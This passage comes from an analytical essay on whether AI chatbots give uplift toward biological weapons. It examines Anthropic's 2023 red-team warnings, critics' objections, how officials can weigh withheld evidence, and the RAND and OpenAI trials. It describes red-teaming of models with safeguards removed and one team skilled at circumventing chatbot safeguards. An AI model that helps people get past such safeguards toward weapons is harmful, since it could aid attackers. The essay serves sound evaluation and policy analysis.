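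The second use is harder to defend. A few pages later, Seger and colleagues wrote that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". That sentence leaves out the caveat about small effects, the two-to-three-year forecast and the condition that the models were unprotected. It also names Claude 2, although Anthropic had not said in its post which version of Claude the experts tested. Seger and colleagues cited Anthropic's post and a Washington Post article about Amodei's testimony for this claim, but both lead back to the same unpublished study and should be counted as one piece of evidence.

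A careful reader could have found a much milder assessment than "significant potential" in a footnote to the same paper. There, Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's safety policy, which said that models of the time might provide dangerous information, "but not in a way that significantly elevates risk" compared with sources such as search engines. The policy also said that a model might offer information that was hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to add much risk.

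1a3orn found a similar problem with a claim by Seger and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The nearest passage 1a3orn found in GPT-4's system card, the report OpenAI published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, concerned compounds that were "publicly available online". If anything, this suggests that GPT-4 added little to an internet search. A critic could check whether the sentence about Claude matched Anthropic's summary, but not whether the summary matched the results.

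Any reader could see that the scientific papers in the chain were weak because they had no comparison group limited to a search engine. In an exercise by Esvelt and his colleagues, three groups of students without graduate training in science used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. A newer paper by Gopal and colleagues, which 1a3orn added to the review, also lacked this comparison. In that study, people with some training in biology questioned two versions of an open-weight model about obtaining a dangerous pathogen and found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had already worked out every step from public sources.

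One of the researchers on the newer paper replied to 1a3orn in the comments. The researcher agreed that a search control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. Because the team had published its design, an outsider could notice the missing control group and get one of the researchers to concede the flaw. 1a3orn could find no study in the chain that might have shown open models to be safe, with the possible exception of Anthropic's, about which outsiders knew almost nothing.

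Readers caught mistakes by 1a3orn too. The post said Seger and colleagues wanted to ban powerful open models, but they had not gone that far and did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the post should have distinguished more carefully between current and future models. 1a3orn had also justified choosing the paper by linking to four policy experts who supposedly praised it, but all four were co-authors of it.

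### Claims about future models

Several commenters argued that 1a3orn had refuted a claim nobody serious was making. They said the worry was about future models, and that Seger and colleagues had written in a footnote that they made no predictions even about the next generation. 1a3orn replied that this footnote was hard to reconcile with Seger and colleagues' advice to assume that the next generation could be dangerous. The two statements are strictly compatible, since people can prepare for something without predicting it, but a policymaker who reads the recommendation will probably treat it as a forecast.

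The SecureBio researcher offered a better defence, suggesting that anyone who thinks language models will not help with biological weapons should say whether they would also bet on the models having almost no effect on biology or drug research over the next three to ten years. Few people would take that bet, and much of the knowledge behind treatments also has harmful uses. 1a3orn did not deny that models might speed up laboratory work, but compared them to a spreadsheet, which speeds up everybody's work about equally. 1a3orn thought an argument from convenience alone would also have justified outlawing Google Search.

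The bet is a good reason to expect that models will give an attacker some help, but it does not show how much help or how soon. Anthropic had told the Senate that the danger might arrive in two to three years, and a critic could not check that claim without knowing how fast models were improving. Gryphon had measured this but published no figures.

### Which chatbot was behind the test tubes?

Readers of the free opening of the Bloomberg Law article cannot tell which company's chatbot was behind the box of test tubes at the White House, because it mentions only "an AI chatbot". *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a blog post by a sceptical chemist, quotes a later passage that credits Claude. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his findings. Casagrande asked Esvelt to buy synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested,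 and Claude had also given tips on buying it. Casagrande then assembled the box himself.

In the conflicting New York Times account, Dance credits ChatGPT with the instructions, including which materials to buy, and Esvelt with packing the box.

Both accounts could be partly right. Claude might have suggested the pathogen and ChatGPT might have explained how to assemble it. But the accounts differ on which chatbot gave the advice on buying materials and on who filled the box. Neither news organisation appears to have corrected its version, and nobody involved appears to have settled the matter publicly.

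The box supports Anthropic's findings only if the chatbot was Claude. The officials in the room could have asked which chatbot it was. Everyone else could find out from a dated transcript with the dangerous parts blacked out, if one were published.

Chemjobber was unimpressed by either possibility and joked that Casagrande might as well have shown the officials a raw steak. The comparison is partly fair, because the DNA was not infectious without technical laboratory work. But it goes too far, because sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, which they would have no reason to do if buying the material were as harmless as buying a steak.

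Confidentiality agreements can keep the public from learning which AI product a finding concerns. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, told the Times that the chatbot had described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

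The Times did more than Anthropic had in 2023 to let outsiders judge the evidence. It showed transcripts from Esvelt and other scientists to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and published some of their opinions under their names. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Their judgements were informed, but the report describes no attempt to time the same tasks with a search engine.

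The companies defended themselves with arguments much like 1a3orn's. According to The Star, which reprinted the article, a Google spokesperson said the information in Esvelt's chats with its model was already public, which is the substitution argument. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, made a version of the blocker argument by distinguishing plausible-sounding text from "what they'd need to act". She accepted that AI posed risks, and her position doesn't contradict Anthropic's 2023 warnings, which were about models without safeguards. But these reassurances are as hard to check as the original warnings, because most of the transcripts are still private.

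### Secret evidence and the people who hold it

A SecureBio employee thought that 1a3orn had overlooked information hazards. The employee wrote that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, so they give only some of their reasons in public. The employee also acknowledged that these people can misinterpret secret evidence. Such mistakes are harder to catch because fewer people can examine the evidence.

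1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias. 1a3orn added that it should explain what would count as evidence against the risk, and pay trusted people who disagree with it to take part in its research.

One commenter replied that secret evidence is normal in security law, since legislators often rely on what intelligence agencies know about spying or nuclear weapons. Another brought up the false claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The first commenter's argument is a fair reason to keep dangerous evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to let a company decide which officials see the evidence about its own product and how much of it they see. Anthropic seems to have recognised this difficulty, because in July 2023 it called for impartial third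 parties to carry out national security tests.

A commenter who defended making developers liable for misuse set out the argument in four steps. As far as the commenter knew, only one step relied on information too dangerous to publish. That step was the claim that models without safeguards would soon meet both of 1a3orn's conditions, if they did not already. 1a3orn wanted this claim tested, and the commenter thought researchers could make progress on it reasonably safely through more thorough risk evaluations.

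1a3orn was also suspicious of the funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with the effective altruism movement, had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, and had also funded others in the citation chain. 1a3orn thought the funder might have paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups, or might have got the footnotes it wanted for a policy it already favoured. The truth could also lie between the two.

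Commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher 1a3orn relied on for the claim that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon was based. An employee of another group funded by Open Philanthropy reported that the funder had suggested only one project in the employee's year and a half there. This is weak evidence against deliberate influence, and it does not rule out the subtler bias of a funder mostly choosing people who already share its worries.

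Commercial interests also make the claims harder to assess. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed, so rules against open-weight models would mainly hurt its competitors. Seger and colleagues themselves warned that companies might use safety concerns "as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". Gryphon was building tests for AI developers, and demand for those tests would grow with concern about the risk. But Anthropic was reporting a danger in its own product, which could put off customers and invite regulation. Companies that release open models have the opposite incentive, to play down the danger. Readers also cannot check the interests of 1a3orn, a pseudonymous critic.

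Conflicts of interest matter less when readers can inspect the work. Readers can see that the student exercise lacked a control group, no matter who paid for it, and they can confirm 1a3orn's quotations without knowing who 1a3orn is. They could inspect so little of Anthropic's study that they had to judge it by whether they trusted the company.

### What reviewers could test in 2026

Outside reviewers had more information in September 2026, when they assessed Anthropic's conclusion that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. Based on the public evidence, the reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons.

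Anthropic had published enough about its tests for the reviewers to criticise particular choices. They could see that the conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. They could also see that Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for this threshold since May.

The reviewers also questioned whether one test was fair. It compared Anthropic's model with people on a biological design task. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the people's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Those prices imply a wider gap, of about 6 to 15 times, if tokens are the model's only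 cost. The model might have done better with more resources, so the test could have underestimated its ability. Readers can repeat or dispute this calculation, which nobody could do with the "likely small" claim in 2023.

Anthropic could publish these details more safely because it was reporting that the model lacked an ability. Even so, the reviewers found no sign that it had asked any outside group to check the chemical and biological finding, although it had given outsiders access to a similar version of the model to test for other risks. Most of the finding rested on experts' opinions, which the reviewers could learn only from Anthropic's account.

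## How can an official weigh a claim whose evidence is withheld?

In a private briefing, an official sees more than critics such as 1a3orn could, but the company still chooses what to show. The official may have no training in biology, yet has to decide whether to spend money, write a rule or wait. Probability theory and the philosophy of expertise can help the official work out which missing evidence matters most, though they can't supply it.

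### Four claims in one warning

The 2023 warning combined four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What a private briefing could establish by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model gives correct answers | Specialists mark repeated answers against a key | Nearly everything, if the official brought a scientist to read the answers and scores |
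| Advantage: the answers add to what a search engine gives | A trial with a control group | The experts' opinion, and the preliminary result of RAND's small trial |
| Obstacle: the addition removes something that really stops attackers | Studies of why past attackers failed; laboratory trials with novices | The experts' reasons for thinking so |
| Trend: later models will help more | The same questions put to older and newer models | The measured gap between versions, but not whether it would keep growing |

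A briefing is most convincing on accuracy, because an official can read a correct and frightening answer on the spot. The official can then easily assume that the other three claims are true as well. In 2025, Anthropic used separate tests for knowledge, advantage and practical ability. It tested knowledge with questions and answers, advantage with planning trials that included a group limited to the internet, and practical ability with laboratory work.

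Whether the model removes an obstacle depends on who the attacker is, and a model that is useless to a novice could still help a specialist. The Star reports that Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but worried about AI in experienced hands. The bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn said that experienced people often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon.

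The government may also know more than the company about what stops an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 post that governments have their own knowledge of what hostile groups plan and intend. An official can use that knowledge in the briefing instead of relying on the company's experts to guess.

The four claims must all be true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose an official thinks it 80 per cent likely that the answers are accurate and, if they are, 25 per cent likely that they add much to what a search engine provides. The chance of uplift is 20 per cent. A briefing that proves only that the answers are accurate raises that chance to just 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any official who doubts the advantage over a search engine more than the accuracy will get a similar result.

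### How far should the evidence move an official?

The usual measure of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, because the official was just as likely to see it either way.

To use the ratio, the official converts a starting belief into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability. A belief of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The table applies this method to three things an official might hear. All the probabilities are invented.

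| What the official hears | Probability if uplift is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts were alarmed" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A controlled trial found uplift | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |
| The same trial found no uplift | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 5% |

For the alarmed experts, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 per cent (0.375 ÷ 1.375). For the positive trial, the new odds are 0.25 × 16 = 4, which is a probability of 80 per cent (4 ÷ 5).

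The figure of 0.6 is high because experts can be alarmed by a model that gives no uplift. Casagrande wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were. In early 2023 many scientists expected little of chatbots, so an expert could be shocked when one explained something already available in a university library.

Anthropic could fairly reply that specialists with decades of experience know what is in the library, so they would rarely be alarmed for nothing. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the ratio would double to 3 and the official's belief would rise to 43 per cent. The dispute would then narrow to how often such experts raise false alarms.

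Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose a company consulted three experts, who judged separately, and would say "experts were alarmed" if even one of them was. The chance of hearing this is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if uplift is real and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 if it is not. The ratio falls to 1.07, so the official's estimate that uplift is real should rise only from 20 to 21 per cent. If the official learns instead that the company asked three experts and all three were alarmed, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the estimate should rise to 46 per cent.

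There is no evidence that Anthropic picked its most worried experts, but in July 2023 it did not say how many experts it had used. Asking for that number could make its testimony far more informative.

Controlled trials are less vulnerable to selective reporting, but it still weakens them as evidence. If a company ran three independent trials and mentioned only a positive one, the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to about 7, and an official's belief in the claim would reach 63 per cent instead of 80. Selection also happens between companies, since a firm that finds nothing worrying has little reason to ask for a meeting.

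### When two briefers count as one

An official who hears the same warning from Anthropic and then from Gryphon can be wrong to feel doubly sure, for reasons the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave in *Experts* (2001).

Call the claim H and the two briefers X and Y. The likelihood ratio for hearing both of them assert H is the product of two fractions:

P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)

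multiplied by

P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)

When one person endorses a claim, a second person's agreement adds no evidence if the second would be just as likely to agree whether the claim was true or false. Goldman calls the second person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who repeats the first person's opinion only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

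Counting the same evidence twice causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger. An official who counts one set of alarmed experts twice ends up 36 per cent confident in the claim instead of 27. One who counts the same positive trial twice ends up 98 per cent confident instead of 80, and 98 per cent might seem high enough to justify almost any policy.

Amodei and Casagrande both drew on the study their firms had done together, so their claims about it count as one source. But Casagrande's firm had also worked with other developers, and that work could have led him to a different view, so he was not merely repeating Anthropic.

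RAND's trial is a better example of a second source. Gryphon helped to run it, so the two sources were not fully independent, but the trial had a control group and its results could have contradicted the red team's findings. They partly did so on the scientific part of the attack plan. An official can judge a second source by whether it would have revealed an error in the first.

### What the test tubes were worth

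The box of test tubes at the White House in 2023 illustrates the likelihood ratio. Officials could probably have seen the same box even if chatbots gave no uplift at all. In both press accounts, Esvelt, a geneticist, helped to prepare it, and he would presumably have known what to buy without a chatbot's advice. The ratio for uplift is therefore close to 1.

The box was much better evidence that people can order the ingredients, since nobody could have filled the tubes if every supplier had refused. But one successful purchase does not show how often such orders succeed. Esvelt's slides on the California State Assembly's website describe a more systematic test, in which 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA fragments. An official who wants to know whether sellers screen orders properly should give that figure far more weight than the box.

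Someone who bought the ingredients would still need to do technical laboratory work to make them infectious. According to Esvelt's slides, thousands of skilled people could do that work. An official could learn from the box that those people face too few checks, but not that a chatbot had enabled anyone else to do it.

It would have helped the officials if someone of similar training had tried to fill a second box using only a search engine. If that person had failed or taken much longer, that would have been some evidence that the AI gave an advantage. If the two boxes had matched, that would have been evidence against it. Both could have held harmless stand-ins.

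Bloomberg called the demonstration a "stunt" that alarmed officials and alerted them to the danger. Alerting them may have been a reasonable aim, since officials have many other threats to think about. But they were alarmed by how easily someone had bought the ingredients, which is a problem with the sale of DNA whether or not chatbots exist.

### What was "disquieting" worth?

Amodei's remark that everyone Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting" deserves very little weight as evidence of uplift. The listeners were reacting to material Anthropic had chosen, so their reaction largely reflected the company's own view. Anthropic also reported the reaction itself, and officials rarely tell a presenter that a briefing on biological weapons didn't worry them.

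Suppose listeners would call such a briefing disquieting 95 per cent of the time if uplift was real, and 85 per cent of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so hearing that one listener was disquieted would raise an official's estimate of the chance that uplift is real from 20 per cent to 22. The listeners' unanimous agreement adds little, because they were probably all responding to much the same presentation.

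The remark would deserve more weight if one of the listeners had sent scientists to test the model, because that listener could then have discovered if Anthropic was wrong. It was still useful, because senators learned from it that the material existed and that other people had seen it. A senator who accepted the offer of a private briefing could ignore the remark and judge the material directly.

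### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

Goldman was mainly concerned with how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the layperson can have other reasons for thinking the expert's reasons are good. His point matters more when a company withholds the evidence, because then even a qualified scientist is in the layperson's position.

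Alvin Goldman's paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge rival experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests, and their track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best guide. A layperson can't check a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 today, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such forecasts right presumably knows something that others don't.

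In 2023 Amodei had a track record on one of the four claims. He told senators that in 2018 he was among the first researchers to document the smooth improvement of AI systems, and that he had seen the pattern hold many times since. That is a reason to trust him about the trend in general ability, but a weaker reason to trust him about when general ability becomes help with a weapon, which nobody had successfully forecast before.

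Casagrande's experience as a weapons inspector was relevant to the claim about obstacles, but neither man had a record of predicting how much more a chatbot would help people than a search engine would. An official should therefore ask what each expert has been right about, not just whether the expert is distinguished.

To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors, but in only 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and how they describe the answers, so this difference could arise without anyone lying.

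The direction of any bias is harder to judge in Anthropic's case, because the company was warning about its own product. Amodei also told senators that rigorous testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. A slowdown would have hurt his company, but also its competitors. An official therefore can't simply correct for a known bias and has to rely more on the other signs.

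Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, a listener may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without following the details. He warns that quick, polished answers are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

The July 2023 hearing barely tested Anthropic's claims about biology. The other two witnesses, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, were AI researchers, and nobody who had seen Anthropic's evidence was there to argue against it. In December, Casagrande himself raised the main objection, that there was no comparison with a search engine. An official can take that as a modest sign of reliability, since Casagrande could have left it out.

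Using any of these signs takes some expertise. An official has to know which biologists work independently of one another and which objections are serious. A government with its own specialists can find this out more easily. The New York Times article reprinted by The Star in April 2026 reported that several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch in the previous year and had not been replaced. A White House official told the Times that some staff on the council and at several agencies were still working on biodefence.

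### Acting without being sure

An official can act on a claim without believing it. Suppose a measure costs C, and would prevent harm worth B if the claim is true and none if it is false. The expected benefit is B times the probability that the claim is true, so the measure is worth taking when that probability is above C ÷ B.

If a measure costs 1 and would avert a harm of 20, the threshold for taking it is a probability of 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If it costs 10 and would avert the same harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. An official who starts at 20 per cent should therefore take the first measure and reject the second. Hearing that experts were alarmed raises the official's estimate to 27 per cent, which changes neither decision. A positive controlled trial raises it to 80 per cent, so the official should then take the second measure too.

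The same arithmetic can estimate the trial's value before it is run. With the invented numbers used earlier, the trial has a 20 per cent chance of finding uplift (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). If it does, the expensive measure has an expected net benefit of 6 (0.8 × 20 − 10). If it does not, the official leaves things as they are. The trial is therefore worth up to 1.2 (0.2 × 6), and the official should pay for it if it costs less than that.

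This is a good argument for funding measurement, as Amodei asked Congress to do through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An official who thinks the warning is probably wrong can still support a trial, because it could save the government from an expensive mistake, whether that is acting on a false warning or ignoring a true one.

Real values of B are very uncertain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) tried to estimate B for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He considered future AI systems that enabled another 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus in a laboratory and helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he estimated, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 extra expected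 deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in harm. These are averages over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with a terrible one.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of extra deaths was about half the model's. Their typical 90 per cent range for total expected deaths with such AI systems ran from 550 to 250,000 a year.

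Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the added harm. On Righetti's estimate it would avert $10 billion in harm if the claim is true, so it is worth its cost if the claim has at least a 10 per cent chance of being true. On the reviewers' median it would avert about $5 billion, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent. Two officials who agree about what chatbots can do could therefore still disagree about the measure because they use different estimates of the harm.

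Screening DNA orders averts harm even if the claim about chatbots is false, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. A skilled attacker who never uses AI still needs materials. If screening costs 1 and averts harm of 2 from such attackers alone, it is worth doing whatever an official believes about AI. The result from the 38 providers directly supports screening, and an official can act on it without secret evidence from an AI company.

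The main doubts about screening concern how well it works. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current screening as uneven across the industry and likely to become less effective as AI advances, and it recommends a standard system. In June 2026, *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), noted new letters calling for screening, but by October a Senate bill on the subject had not moved since January.

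Restricting open-weight models requires much more evidence, because it would take useful tools away from researchers and companies and would prevent little harm if attackers could download a similar model from another country. The case for restriction also depends on every part of the claim being true. An official who is 80 per cent sure of uplift, but sees only an even chance that the uplift removes a real obstacle, should put the chance of both at 40 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent bar for restriction.

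Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that nobody can recall a model once it is released. If a catastrophe would be ten times worse than the example assumes, B rises to 200 and the bar drops to 5 per cent. But irreversibility is a stronger argument for a short delay than for a lasting ban. A government can end a delay once trial results are in, so a delay does less harm and needs less evidence to justify it.

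### Setting the bar before the briefing

Officials can more easily set honest standards of evidence before they hear anything alarming. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a case from 2023, when an animal virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to tell the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and waited.

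He wants officials to agree on similar triggers for AI and biology. One is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Another is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He points out that a model answering a dangerous question meets neither condition. Under these triggers, evidence that a model's answers were accurate would not be enough to prompt a response, however frightening the answers were.

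Panjabi pairs each trigger with an action, but the two don't always fit. For the trigger about people without advanced training, the action is to have independent evaluators test models before release. Officials would need those evaluators in place beforehand to notice that the trigger had occurred. Such testing is a relatively easy measure that a government should take early, and the trigger would work better for a more burdensome one, such as a restriction.

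### How much evidence should policy wait for?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, addresses the same problem for AI policy in general. It argues that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. It calls for research on how much risk AI adds to existing technology, which for biological weapons is close to the question of uplift. It also calls on governments and researchers to generate evidence through model evaluations, red teaming and incident reporting, not just wait for it.

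*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and disclose what suits them. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some dangers are also hard to measure or have no precedent. The paper also notes that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

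Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, and process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including independent risk assessments and documents that the public sees in redacted form and the authorities see in full.

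This fits the cost thresholds, because process rules are usually cheap and need little evidence, while restrictions are expensive and need a lot. Casper and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues both want stronger evidence for costlier policies, so they disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the other group's proposals are too vague and give regulators no particular role. They also complain that five of the article's 17 co-authors had commercial ties to the AI industry that it did not disclose, a version of Goldman's point about interests.

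The comparison between AI firms and tobacco firms is difficult to apply to biological weapons. Tobacco firms hid the danger of their products, whereas Anthropic announced a danger in 2023 and asked for regulation. Selective disclosure is still a worry, because a company that wants a rule can choose what to reveal just as easily as one that opposes it, so an official should want the full results in both cases.

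The other difficulty is that process rules may be more burdensome in this field. Casper and colleagues think the worst consequence of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. But a full report on a biological red-team study is hazardous, and every additional copy has to be protected. Government agencies can do that, but any assessment of such a rule should include the cost of secure storage and qualified readers.

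A company may not have good records of its red-team findings, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. An opposing lawyer could use such a document in court. A company that follows this advice may be able to offer an official little more than a conversation. If the law required companies to record test results, every later briefing could draw on written records.

### Questions an official can ask

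None of these questions requires the company to reveal an agent, a method or a model's answer.

1. How many experts took part, who chose them, and how many were not alarmed? The answer shows whether the official is hearing from a whole panel or only its most worried members.
2. How did people with only a search engine do on the same task, and how long did each group have? If nobody has run that comparison, the advantage is still an opinion.
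3. How many tests and trials did you run in total, and what did the reassuring ones find?
4. What result would have convinced you that the danger was small, and did you write it down before you started?
5. Which kind of attacker would this help, and what evidence do you have that missing knowledge is what stops them?
6. What did older and newer models score on the same questions?
7. Have the other people briefing the government on this seen separate evidence, or are they relying on your study?
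8. Which scientist who doubts your conclusion has seen the full results, and may I speak to that person without you in the room?
9. Which of the measures you recommend would still be worth its cost if you turned out to be wrong?

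## Did later published studies bear out the 2023 warnings?

Amodei's forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026. It would have come true if, by then, a model without safeguards could supply every step towards a weapon that the 2023 models had missed. The best test would be a controlled trial in which people with such a model attempt the real work or a harmless stand-in for it. A high score on a biology quiz wouldn't settle the question, and neither does the lack of a known attack, since developers added safeguards and very few people try to make such weapons.

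Casagrande's timeline was shorter. He thought models able to truly aid misuse might be available within about a year, or around the end of 2024. Both men wrote about what might happen, so no single result can refute either forecast.

Researchers have since tested chatbots using quizzes, exercises in writing attack plans, and laboratory work. Chatbots have looked most dangerous on the quizzes and least dangerous in the laboratory, and much of the disagreement about the 2023 warnings is about which of those results to believe.

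### RAND's result before and after publication

Casagrande wrote to the Senate forum in December 2023, the month before RAND published the results of its planning experiment. Outsiders can therefore compare an insider's early account with the final numbers, which is usually not possible.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams of three researchers, drawn from RAND and Gryphon, 12 of which were used in the main comparison. Each team took one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot. RAND did not name the chatbots, calling them LLM A and LLM B.

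Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to debate their first scores before settling on final ones. The overall score was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. A plan that scored 5 and 1 therefore got 2.2 overall, while one that scored 3 on both got 3.

In the table below, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

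| Average score | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both chatbots | p-value, both chatbots against internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Biological | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |

Casagrande had told the forum that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better. In the published results, they scored about 0.3 points higher, a difference far from significant. He had also reported no significant difference on the scientific side, which the published results support.

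Neither document explains the change. Casagrande may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense, though he used the same word about the scientific scores in a way that sounds statistical. Or he may have seen early scores, from before the experts' meeting. That meeting lowered the average plan's score by more than half a point, which would have narrowed the gap if the chatbot teams lost more points than the others.

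He may also have been thinking mainly of LLM A. Teams using it beat the internet-only team on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. Mouton and colleagues give a p-value of 0.14 for that comparison. Pairing the teams by scenario and testing only for an improvement lowers it to about 0.05, so an analyst could in good faith have called the result borderline significant. That analyst would have had to leave out LLM B, whose teams did slightly worse than the internet-only ones.

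Casagrande warned that the finding was preliminary and came from few teams. Still, a senator who read his statement would have believed that an experiment had shown chatbots helping with half of an attack plan, and the scores RAND published a month later did not support that. Anyone can check his statement against those scores, but outsiders cannot do the same for the red-team findings of July 2023.

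RAND's published result has its own weaknesses. With so few teams, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. The best of the 15 plans came from an extra team skilled at getting around chatbot safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its score to diligent reading of the scientific literature. That team also finished late and skipped the full scoring process.

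More importantly, the chatbots had their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and LLM B's safeguards slowed its teams down. Anthropic's warning was about models without safeguards, which RAND did not test. RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this might overstate the findings of a study that looked only at planning. He was right, and the experiment couldn't have ruled out a modest benefit even for planning.

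### OpenAI's near miss

OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), at the end of the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their half of the trial matches Anthropic's warning much more closely than RAND's experiment did.

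Each person had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. It based each task on a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. The markers did not know who had used a chatbot.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
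| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

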